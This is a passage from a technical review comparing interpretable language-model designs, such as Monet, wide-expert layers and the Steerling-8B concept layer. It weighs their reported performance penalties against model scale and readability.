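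Park and colleagues compared Monet with LLaMA-style transformers trained on the same 100 billion tokens. They report average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt. The last column gives the estimated size of a transformer that would match the left-right version's score.

| Transformer | Monet | Transformer score | Monet, input-output | Monet, left-right | Size multiplier, left-right |
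|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M | 850M | 49.2 | 46.6 | 48.5 | below 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 51.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.8B | 4.1B | 56.7 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 0.6 |

Without the worked examples, the last two multipliers are 0.8 and 0.7. Park and colleagues describe Monet as competitive at every size, and the differences in accuracy points are small. But accuracy rises slowly with size, so the 1.7-point gap at the largest scale corresponds to losing more than a third of the parameters. Benchmarks are too noisy to show whether the penalty is growing, and their scores can't be converted into nats.

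Monet does far better than running a model on the output of sparse autoencoders. Running Google's Gemma 2 2B this way lowered its average score without worked examples from 57.1 to 47.3 with autoencoders on the MLPs, and to 33.7 with them on the residual stream.

The evidence that each expert has one meaning is mostly examples. One expert, labeled "chemical compounds", activates on the formulas of sulfur oxides and carbon tetrachloride. The text that activates it most strongly also includes "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which look like names of product recipes. Park and colleagues also report removing knowledge of a subject or language by switching off groups of experts, without harming general performance. Attention and the residual stream are standard.

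### Experts that each write one number

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already be easier to interpret than dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept from a limited number of neurons. Probes on experts often did almost as well with one neuron as with many, while single-neuron probes on dense MLPs struggled. This gives some support to the prediction by Elhage and colleagues that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition, though a neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to concepts that weren't tested. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) builds on the same property by designing experts that make the MLP both wide and sparsely active.

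The outputs are a different matter, because all the selected experts add to the same stream. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, assign each expert its own place to write. Their layers have 768 experts with eight neurons each, of which 38 run on any token. Every expert reads the whole stream but writes only one of its 768 numbers. They trained two 19-layer models of each type on 10 billion tokens, half science and half code, and matched the compute per token almost exactly:

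| Model | Parameters | Multiplications per token | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5M | 133.2M | 2.45 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 363.7M | 137.8M | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Wide experts | 274.2M | 133.4M | 2.42 | 0.523 |

The readable design predicts as well as the dense model at equal compute, though it has 2.6 times as many parameters. But a developer who can use that many parameters could instead train an ordinary mixture of experts, which predicts 0.20 nats better than the readable design with 3% more compute and a third more parameters. The dense baseline's MLPs are also unusually narrow, with only 455 neurons to match compute, whereas a LLaMA-style model of this width would have about 2,000. Routing uses up much of the compute saved by running only 38 of the 768 experts, since scoring them all takes about 590,000 multiplications per layer and running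 the selected 38 takes only about 470,000.

To produce the readability score, a language model describes individual numbers in the MLP's output, much as in the neuron tests described earlier. A correction subtracts the score that a description of a different number would earn. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.489 on the dense model's outputs and 0.556 on the wide-expert model's. The readable design therefore roughly matches an autoencoder without needing one, but the score again covers only the strongest activations.

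Mankash and colleagues also used the numbers to steer the model. One detector recognized requests about building explosives, and a stored set of seven values then pushed the model towards refusing. After the prompt "Assistant: I am", the model's next word could begin a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. With the same method, the dense model's counts were 2 and 0. The test checked only that word, not whether the model would go on to refuse.

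The separation holds only within a single MLP's output. The model then adds each number to the residual stream, where the same position also receives values from attention and from a different expert in each of the other layers. Later layers can combine the positions in any way.

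## A layer of named concepts before the output: Steerling-8B

In Mankash and colleagues' model, later layers can mix the experts' outputs once they enter the residual stream. A concept bottleneck avoids this by putting the readable units between the last layer and the output. People name the units in advance and train the model to activate each one when its topic comes up.

The largest language model of this kind is Steerling-8B, from the startup Guide Labs. It has 8.4 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Monet model. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the layer causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". The evidence for this is weak because they show the loss gap only in graphs, the curves they fitted are not parallel, and they did not train an ordinary model of Steerling-8B's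 size.

### Earlier concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced concept bottlenecks for classifiers. Their models first predict a set of human-chosen properties, then compute the label as a weighted sum of them. Generating text or images takes more information than any fixed list of properties can hold, so Ismail and colleagues (2024) added a channel of unnamed concepts to carry the rest, with a training loss that discourages the two sets from overlapping. Ismail later led the design of Steerling-8B's architecture. Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottlenecks into language models, but with narrow lists of concepts that they drew up with ChatGPT. Their list for news articles consisted of categories such as sport and business. Ley and colleagues (2026) replaced names with examples in PRISM, which forms each prediction from a mixture of prototypes tied to groups of similar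 training texts.

### How a score splits into concepts

Up to its last layer, Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. It is also a diffusion model that generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model fills in the masks in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask gives the model a learned state for "no information here". They measure how much an input word mattered by comparing it with a mask in the same position.

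The concept layer takes the transformer's final vector for one position, h, and splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the named part. Each of 33,732 named concepts has its own vector, and a small network gives it an activation between 0 and 1. k̂ is the sum of the vectors weighted by their activations.
- û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns during training.
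- ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û.

As in a Backpack, the language-model head is linear, so the score for a token y splits the same way:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

W_y is the head's vector for that token. The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose the text so far is "The judge adjourned the" and the candidate is "court". With invented numbers and only a few active concepts, the score might be:

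| Part | Activation | Vector's score for "court" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: legal proceedings | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Named: racket sports | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Named: informal tone | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concept 1 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Unnamed concept 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Remainder | | | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 7.5 |

Setting the legal concept to zero, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score by exactly 2.7. That makes "court" about 15 times less likely relative to a token that the concept doesn't affect. By the measure described earlier, concepts account for 88% of this score, but the named ones only 36%. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token.

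Madsen and colleagues note that the three parts always add up to the original h. The sum is exact because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the same thing in a diagram of the model, where the last steps take the concept information out of the vector and add it back. If nobody intervenes, the head receives the same vector it would have received without the concept layer.

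Any list of vectors, even random ones, would allow an equally exact split. The split's usefulness depends on how little the remainder carries and on whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Editing a concept requires keeping the remainder fixed, because recomputing it would cancel the edit.

### Where the names come from

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so they built one with a pipeline called Atlas. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, which produced 14 million distinct tags. The pipeline then grouped the tags, removed duplicates and gave each group a name and a description. The concepts include subjects, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and features of style, such as sarcasm. A smaller model then labeled the training text, about 11 billion passages, with the concepts each passage contains.

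To check the names, the team showed annotators words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. The annotators judged the words to form a recognizable concept 55% of the time and found them incoherent or noisy 17% of the time. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well several candidate names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names scored highest, averaging 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The study didn't test whether the concept inside the trained model means the same thing as its name.

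### Training the concepts

The training objective adds three terms to the usual prediction loss, all with equal weight:

L = L_prediction + L_concept + L_reconstruction + L_independence

- L_concept rewards the model for activating the right named concepts. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training uses the probability that at least one token activates it. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78.
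- L_reconstruction is the squared distance between û and the part of h that the correct named concepts leave unexplained. Reducing it pushes the remainder towards zero.
- L_independence penalizes covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed concepts do not repeat what the named ones already carry.

The last two terms adjust only the part of the network that produces the unnamed concepts. They don't change the transformer, which limits how much they can hurt its predictions.

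Another risk is leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name doesn't mention. A "sports" concept might also encode gender, for example, if that helped prediction. To limit this, training replaces the model's own k̂ with the one that the true labels imply, every time at first and half of the time later. In a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, phasing out the replacement completely had no measurable effect on predictions. But the match between concepts and their names, on the 1-to-5 scale described earlier, stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when the replacement was kept.

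Madsen and colleagues tested a version of the same model without the remainder, an uninterpreted channel, so that every score came entirely from concepts. This version's loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, leveled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. The team kept the remainder, partly because they did not know how much more performance larger models would lose without it. During training, they randomly dropped it at some positions to discourage the model from relying on it.

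The team also compromised by compressing the full set of vectors for the unnamed concepts to a rank of 256, because storing 4,096 numbers for each would take more than 400 million parameters. This had no measurable effect on predictions, but the share of each score that concepts explained fell from about 90% to 80%. The more than 100,000 compressed vectors also have to overlap heavily, because they lie in a space of only 256 dimensions. The 33,732 named vectors can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions either. Giving each concept its own vector therefore doesn't prevent overlap, though Madsen and colleagues cite it as the reason the layer "sidesteps superposition by construction."

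### The scaling study

To measure the performance lost to the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token transformers and diffusion models, each with and without the layer, on the same web text. For each of these four families, they followed the IsoFLOP procedure at four compute levels, with four to six model sizes at each level. The levels ran from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 flops for the families without the concept layer and from 10^19 to about 3 × 10^20 for those with it. The largest transformer had about 5.7 billion parameters.

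They then fitted two formulas to each family. One treats the best loss at each compute level as a power of compute, with no floor, and gives the exponents below. The other uses all the runs and includes a floor. The brackets show 90% intervals.

| Family | Loss exponent | Loss floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
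| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The concept models look better on both measures, with a loss that falls faster with compute and an estimated floor about 0.7 nats lower. Madsen and colleagues say the loss falls faster partly because the concept layer takes up so much of the smallest models that it raises their losses, as described earlier. The table below shows the layer's share at five of their model sizes. The last column is an estimate based on their formula for counting operations.

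| Parameters in the transformer | Concept layer's share of all parameters | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 89% | 66% |
| 86.5 million | 55% | 34% |
| 401 million | 26% | 16% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 4% |

The concept layer uses two thirds of the compute in the smallest concept model. In Steerling-8B, it makes up about 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues project less than 1% for the largest systems.

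That projection assumes the number of concepts stays the same, but the team's goal is a vocabulary of millions. In a model as wide as Steerling-8B, each named concept needs 4,096 numbers to detect it and another 4,096 to represent it. A million concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model, unless the team compressed these too.

### Whether the offset is small and fixed

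In a summary on Guide Labs' website, Madsen and colleagues say that the concept models have the "same slope and a small constant gap" compared with the ordinary ones. The same slope would require equal exponents, but the 90% intervals for their exponents do not overlap in either pair. With each tenfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss falls relative to the ordinary models' by about 2% in the next-token pair and 4% in the diffusion pair. If these trends continued, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

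The technical report gives no numbers for the gap. Its appendices list the compute levels and show that the final phase of training changed the concept diffusion models' best losses by at most 0.11 nats, but they do not list the two families' losses side by side.

The exponents do constrain the gap at the low end. The ordinary models reached at most 10^20 flops. If the concept models were no better at that level, the fitted slopes imply that at 10^19 flops they needed at least 1.5 times the compute of ordinary next-token models, or 2.3 times in the diffusion pair. The penalty was therefore not both small and fixed, because either it was substantial at 10^19 flops or the concept models were already ahead at 10^20.

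Even if the lines were parallel, the compute multiplier would rise as the models improved. On the scale that Madsen and colleagues use, a constant gap is a constant percentage of the total loss, which includes a floor that no model can remove. If the concept model's loss were always 2% higher and the floor were 1.86 nats, the multiplier at Liu and Gore's exponent would rise from about 1.4 to 2.5 as the ordinary model's loss above the floor fell from 1 nat to 0.25.

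The floors are even less reliable than the exponents. The fit probably lowers the concept models' floor to account for the inflated losses of the smallest ones. A lower floor would mean that, with unlimited compute, concept models predict better than ordinary ones, but the head receives the transformer's own vector, so a concept model can't compute anything that an ordinary transformer of the same size couldn't. For diffusion models, the floor also depends on how researchers estimate the loss. Madsen and colleagues applied four methods to the same ordinary models and got floors from 1.9 to 3.4 nats.

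The report is also inconsistent about how the concept layer changes the best split between model size and training text. The exponent for the best model size is 0.632 for ordinary diffusion models. For concept diffusion models, the appendix gives 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in a table, so it is unclear whether the concept layer raises or lowers the exponent.

Madsen and colleagues say their study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but within each family the highest level is only 17 or 31 times the lowest. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no ordinary counterpart.

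### What the 8-billion-parameter model shows

Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10^22 flops to train, about 250 times the highest compute level in the scaling study. Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens used 320 GPUs for three weeks and was followed by "mid-training" on another 150 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.72 nats.

Fitted to the small concept diffusion models, the formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the one without a floor predicted about 2.25. Madsen and colleagues present the first forecast as evidence that developers can plan readable models in the same way as ordinary ones. The actual loss was 0.11 nats higher than that forecast. This is a modest error for such a long extrapolation, but with the fitted floor of 1.94 and Liu and Gore's exponent, it means Steerling-8B did about as well as the forecast for a model with 2.5 times less compute.

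The forecast compares concept models only with other concept models, so it doesn't measure the penalty. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text would have measured it at the size that matters most. The fitted curves can't replace this experiment because the floor for ordinary diffusion models is too uncertain. At the fitted floor of 2.66, an ordinary model would be at most 0.06 nats better than Steerling-8B. At 1.95, the lower end of the floor's interval, the difference could be more than ten times as large.

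Part of the shortfall may come from mistakes in training rather than from the concept layer. The team gradually increased the share of text it masked to about 80%, a schedule that small-scale tests had slightly favored. In the full run, scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. The pretraining text also contained little mathematics or code. The mid-training stage changed the masking and the mix of text, and MMLU accuracy rose by 17 points, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%.

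When it announced the model in February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) put its performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times more data. The later technical report compares it with six open models on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
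| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. They add that it beats models trained with comparable compute. It does beat LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek overall, but it scores below both if the math test GSM8K is left out, and it had just been trained on 16 billion tokens of math text.

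LLaDA is the most relevant comparison because it is also a diffusion model and was trained with only about twice the compute. It scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B on average, with 65.9 against 46.4 on MMLU and 70.3 against 44.4 on GSM8K. Steerling-8B is ahead on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. These differences can't be attributed to the concept layer, because the models also differ in training text, masking and compute. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' own reports, so the testing methods may differ too.

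The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. On six benchmarks, the tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, compared with 45.4 for five similar models. LLaDA scored 54.7. Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B's result as competitive for the amount of pretraining compute.

### How readable the concepts are

Madsen and colleagues found that all four of their readability measures improved with compute in the small models. Three of them changed as follows over Steerling-8B's training:

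| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each score explained by concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between named concepts and their tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The share explained by concepts includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. To learn what the unnamed concepts mean, researchers have to interpret them after training, as they would the neurons of an ordinary model.

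Overlap was the least stable measure. It stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking combined with the model's growing reliance on its own predicted concepts instead of the true labels. They had not seen the problem in their smaller tests. Mid-training with a revised penalty reduced the overlap, but it rose again during instruction tuning, and they have only a hypothesis about why.

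They also describe the overlap after mid-training as better than their forecast. It was better than the forecast from the simpler formula, which uses only compute and predicted 2.16. But a second formula, which uses model size and the amount of training text separately, fitted the small models considerably better and predicted 0.62. The actual overlap was 2.5 times that.

The fourth measure, the error in detecting named concepts, was 0.002 at every stage. An error this low is fairly easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten of them, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would have an error of about 0.0027.

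### Steering before and after mid-training

A model that computes with named concepts should respond when someone strengthens one. To steer Steerling-8B, the team takes a concept's vector, scales it to a standard length, and adds it to the residual stream at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards:

h ← h + γ · (concept vector)

The team sets the strength γ separately for each concept, so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is always the same. To suppress a concept, the team subtracts its vector from the stream and also lowers the scores of the tokens the concept makes more likely. Subtracting the concept's contribution from every score would raise the scores of unrelated tokens, as happened with "problem" and "breakpoints" for a concept about academic publishing.

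The team tested the model on 72 random concepts. For each one, the model generated 128 tokens, and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
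| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but made the text worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, did not activate at any strength. Training had not included added vectors, so the model hadn't learned to respond to them.

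Mid-training therefore included four short phases on about 400 million tokens of text, with labels marking the exact tokens that express each concept. The team added the concept's vector at those tokens and trained the model to activate the concept and favor words typical of it. In a separate test, these phases left benchmark scores almost unchanged, so this kind of control seems to reduce capability little. Steering improved on every measure, but its combined score only matched that of a plain prompt on the pretrained model. Madsen and colleagues do not report a prompting score for the mid-trained model, which may also have become better at following prompts.

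### Commercial interest and outside evaluation

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. Chowdhry (2025) reported in *Guide Labs* that the company raised $9 million to develop readable language models. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, a platform that runs on Steerling-8B. Plant and Guo (2026) describe the platform in *Introducing Clarity* as available by invitation.

Outside reviewers have so far mostly examined the concepts rather than the performance penalty. A forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, like the company's announcement, compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed before the head. It objects to training the model on the same signals that people will use to inspect it, because the model could then look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

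The objection is partly right. Each concept is a real term in the output score, so removing one while holding the remainder fixed has exactly the stated effect. But the head receives the transformer's full vector regardless of the concepts. The concept layer can therefore attach plausible names to a result that the earlier layers computed in some other way, and those layers are as hard to read as any other transformer's. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

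*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. That would weaken one of the main reasons for accepting lower performance, the ability to find the concept responsible for an error and fix it. But the paper says the 33,732 concepts come from a medical atlas, whereas Madsen and colleagues drew theirs from web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. This mismatch raises some doubt about how well its tests suited the model.

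## Why the penalty grows in some designs and shrinks in others

The designs described so far range from small research models to one with 50 billion parameters, and their developers measured the penalty in different ways. The table gives the clearest available figure for each. A size multiplier below 1 or a positive loss gap in nats means the readable model predicts worse than an ordinary one.

| Design | Largest size tested | Penalty | Direction with scale | Readability gained | What stays opaque |
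|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Not reported | Size multiplier 0.5–0.7 | Grows | Neurons seemed much clearer, but no score | Attention, residual stream |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | None measurable | Flat | Clear gain up to 12 billion, small at 50 billion | Features hidden in weak activations |
| TopK on the residual stream | 24 layers | 0.22 nats | Grows | Units respond to fewer kinds of token | Last two layers, attention, MLPs |
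| TopK in the MLP | 5 layers, children's stories | Size multiplier about 0.18 | Untested on ordinary text | Neurons much easier to describe | Attention, residual stream |
| Weight sparsity | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | Not reported | Circuits about 16 times smaller | Most single weights, nodes with several meanings |
| Backpack | 350 million parameters | Size multiplier about 0.7 at 170 million | Mixed results | Exact contribution of each word sense | The transformer that weights the senses |
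| CRATE | 120 million parameters | About 0.3 nats | Grew over the three smallest sizes | Neurons slightly easier to describe | What each dictionary column means |
| Dual-stream | Under 30 million parameters | 0.06–0.20 nats, plus the cost of splitting the stream | Untested | A table of which head feeds which | What the heads pass on, MLPs |
| Prototype Transformer | 12 layers | 0.13 nats | Probably grows | Channels that attract related words | Contents of each channel, MLPs |
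| Codebook features | 410 million parameters | 0.14–0.62 nats | No comparable runs | Codes that steer the topic | Every component without codes |
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | Size multiplier about 0.6 | Seems to grow, but noisy | Some experts with one topic | Attention, residual stream |
| Wide experts | 274 million parameters | None against a dense model, 0.20 nats against ordinary experts | Untested | MLP outputs easier to describe | Attention, residual stream |
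| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | 8.4 billion parameters, no ordinary twin | No figure published | Disputed | Named concepts in each score | The transformer below, the remainder |

Only three of these designs have gone beyond a billion parameters. In their survey, Gao and colleagues also complain that researchers have tested most readable designs only at small or moderate scale. No row shows a size or compute multiplier that clearly improves as models grow. The concept layer is the best candidate for such an improvement, because it adds something to the model instead of restricting what its layers can do.

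### Additions that shrink as a share of the model

A part added to make a model readable uses parameters and compute that an ordinary model could have put into more layers. If the part stays small while the rest of the model grows, the loss of capacity becomes negligible.

The concept layer shrinks relative to the transformer as the model grows, as long as its list of concepts is fixed. Madsen and colleagues point out that the layer's parameters grow in proportion to the width of the residual stream, while the transformer's grow with the square of the width times the number of layers. Doubling the width therefore halves the layer's relative size, and doubling both width and depth cuts it to a quarter.

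Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called this overhead a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier account of the same project. They trained next-token and diffusion models at three sizes, each with and without the concept layer. Both versions had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks, and the gap was smallest in the larger models. Their fitted lines for loss against compute also looked parallel, although the lines Madsen and colleagues later fitted were not.

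A Backpack also adds a network that produces the sense vectors, but this network's share of the model shrinks more slowly. Its size grows with the square of the width, as a transformer layer's does, so only extra depth reduces its share. With 16 senses, the sense network is about as large as six transformer layers, so it would make up 43% of the layer parameters with an 8-layer weighting network, 25% with 18 layers and 7% with 80.

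This may explain why the original Backpacks showed a growing penalty. In the three sizes that Hewitt and colleagues trained, the added part took up 25%, 30% and 27% of all parameters, so its share was not yet falling steadily. Much deeper Backpacks could do better, provided they don't also need more senses. In the original tests, going from 16 to 64 senses lowered the loss further.

### Restrictions on every layer

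Most of the other designs restrict every layer, or nearly every layer, so making the model larger adds more restricted layers and does not dilute the penalty. If the restriction wastes 30% of each layer's capacity, for example, the size multiplier is 0.7 at every size. The loss gap still shrinks as the models improve, for the reason given in the discussion of measurement, but the readable model never matches an unrestricted model of the same size.

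The penalty grows with model size if the restriction wastes more capacity in larger models. A rule that gives each feature its own neuron wastes little when the model tracks few features and much more when it tracks many. Elhage and colleagues saw signs that larger models track more features. They found several cases of "neuron splitting", in which one neuron in a small model seemed to become several in a larger one. For instance, a neuron for hexadecimal text became separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. But splitting also shows that larger models use some of their extra neurons for clear, narrow purposes, so it doesn't prove that the shortage of neurons gets worse.

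The results fit a growing cost better than a constant one, but the evidence is weak in almost every case:

- SoLU alone lost more performance in larger models, but Elhage and colleagues published no figures by size.
- The gap for TopK on the residual stream grew with depth, but the two unrestricted layers probably account for some of that growth.
- CRATE's gap grew from one layer to three, in models where the vocabulary matrix held most of the parameters.
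- The estimates for the Prototype Transformer and Monet rest on two model sizes in one case and on benchmark scores in the other.

Experiments on the remaining restricted designs don't show whether the penalty grows or shrinks with model size. Kerce and Fox trained their dual-stream models at essentially one size, and so did Mankash and colleagues with their wide experts. The codebook experiments used different texts at different sizes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI give a range of compute multipliers for weight sparsity without saying which model sizes it applies to.

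Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which aren't in the table, replace fixed activation functions with learned curves that a person can plot. The survey reports that they often fall behind ordinary MLPs when the model or its input gets larger. The spiking models of Saunders and colleagues, which aren't in the table either, also restrict every layer, by allowing only on-or-off pulses, but the part of their penalty due to spiking fell as compute increased. A restriction in every layer is therefore a reason to expect a lasting penalty, but the penalty won't necessarily grow.

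### What scaling laws imply for a model without superposition

The most general argument for a growing penalty comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which links overlap between features to how loss falls as models grow. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks to compress up to 10,240 features into a much narrower hidden layer. They controlled the overlap through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. Ordinary weight decay pushed the vectors for rare features to zero. Reversing it pulled every vector towards a length of 1, so the network stored every feature and the vectors had to overlap. At the same width, networks with more overlap had lower loss.

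In a space with *m* dimensions, only *m* vectors can all be at right angles to one another, but up to about *m*²/2 can be nearly so, with a typical overlap of 1/√*m* between any two. A stream of 1,024 numbers could therefore hold about 525,000 nearly perpendicular directions, and one of 4,096 numbers about 8.4 million. Forbidding all overlap would cut the number of directions by a factor of about 500 at the smaller width and about 2,000 at the larger one, so the loss grows with the model's width.

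The error caused by overlap is proportional to the square of the overlap, which is 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss. Without overlap, the error comes from the features the model leaves out. Extra width reduces this error only by letting the model represent more of them, and the features it adds are increasingly rare.

Liu and colleagues found that a token's frequency in text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The table below uses that rule and assumes the loss is proportional to how often a missing feature occurs. Each column is relative to its own value at a width of 1,000, so the columns show how fast the loss falls, not which model is better to begin with.

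| Width | Overlap allowed | No overlap, 50,000 features | No overlap, 10 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 8,000 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

With 50,000 features, a model without overlap needs about seven times the width to halve its loss. Liu and colleagues infer that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grew with the width to the power 2.52. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 6 times the parameters with overlap and about 140 times without it. With 10 million features, the model without overlap falls behind even faster.

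These numbers describe an extreme case that no design in the comparison reaches. Liu and colleagues' argument is about the residual stream and the head that reads it, and most readable designs leave the stream alone. A Backpack's fixed vectors can overlap, and so can the concept vectors in Steerling-8B. Weight-sparse models come closest, because they discourage spreading a feature over many channels. But they can also be made much wider without adding nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that widths closer to those of sparse autoencoders, in the millions, might remove the remaining mixed nodes. That would avoid the loss of capacity but add an enormous amount of computation with zeros.

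The argument may also weaken for the largest models. Liu and colleagues note that between roughly 70 and 700 billion parameters, developers seem to have mostly added layers. They expect the loss of these models to depend more on how well the layers process information than on how many features fit in the residual stream. Nobody has worked out how banning superposition would affect that part of the loss.

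Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition, which readable designs try to reduce, so that smaller models can match larger ones. They suggest that nGPT may already benefit from it. nGPT is a transformer that keeps its internal vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at a fixed length. If they are right, ordinary models will improve by becoming harder to read, and the baseline for readable models will keep rising.

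### Low penalties and uninterpreted channels

Judging by the last column, the designs with the smallest penalties may perform well because much of their computation avoids the readable part. Ordinary SoLU models match their baseline, but LayerNorm lets overlapping features through. Steerling-8B gives the head the transformer's complete vector.

Comparisons between designs can't settle this, because the designs differ in too many ways. A better test is to look at cases where researchers opened or closed a channel in the same design:

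| Design | Channel opened | Effect on performance | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | LayerNorm after the activation function | Size multiplier rises from 0.5–0.7 to about 1 | Sight of many weak, overlapping features |
| Concept layer, 1.5 billion parameters | A remainder beside the concepts | HellaSwag accuracy rises from 31% to 36% | An explanation for part of each score |
| TopK on the residual stream | Last two layers unrestricted | About two thirds of the loss gap disappears | Sparse units in the layers nearest the output |
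| CRATE for images | A path around the neurons | Accuracy rises by 0.7 points | The guarantee that everything passes through the neurons |
| Backpack | An MLP after the weighted sum | About a sixth of the loss gap disappears | Contributions that add up to the score |

Performance improved in all five cases. The survey describes the same trade-off in concept bottlenecks. A strict bottleneck discards whatever its concepts don't cover, while adding a side channel restores performance but makes the explanation less complete. The survey calls the performance lost by forcing representations to match human concepts an "alignment tax".

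The history of Steerling-8B shows how easily a removed channel can return. Ismail and colleagues described a concept layer with no direct path from the transformer to the head, which received only the sum of the named and unnamed concepts. By the time Madsen and colleagues published the technical report, the design included the remainder, and they found in a test that leaving it out raised the loss. It is unclear why the earlier comparison showed so little difference, but one possible reason is that its average covered several tests on which small models score near chance.

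The amount by which opaque components reduce the penalty varies a great deal between designs, which is the best evidence against treating every low penalty as a sign of hidden computation. The Backpack gained little from its opaque MLP because most of its penalty comes from the parameters used for sense vectors. A Backpack could perform better without losing its most readable property.

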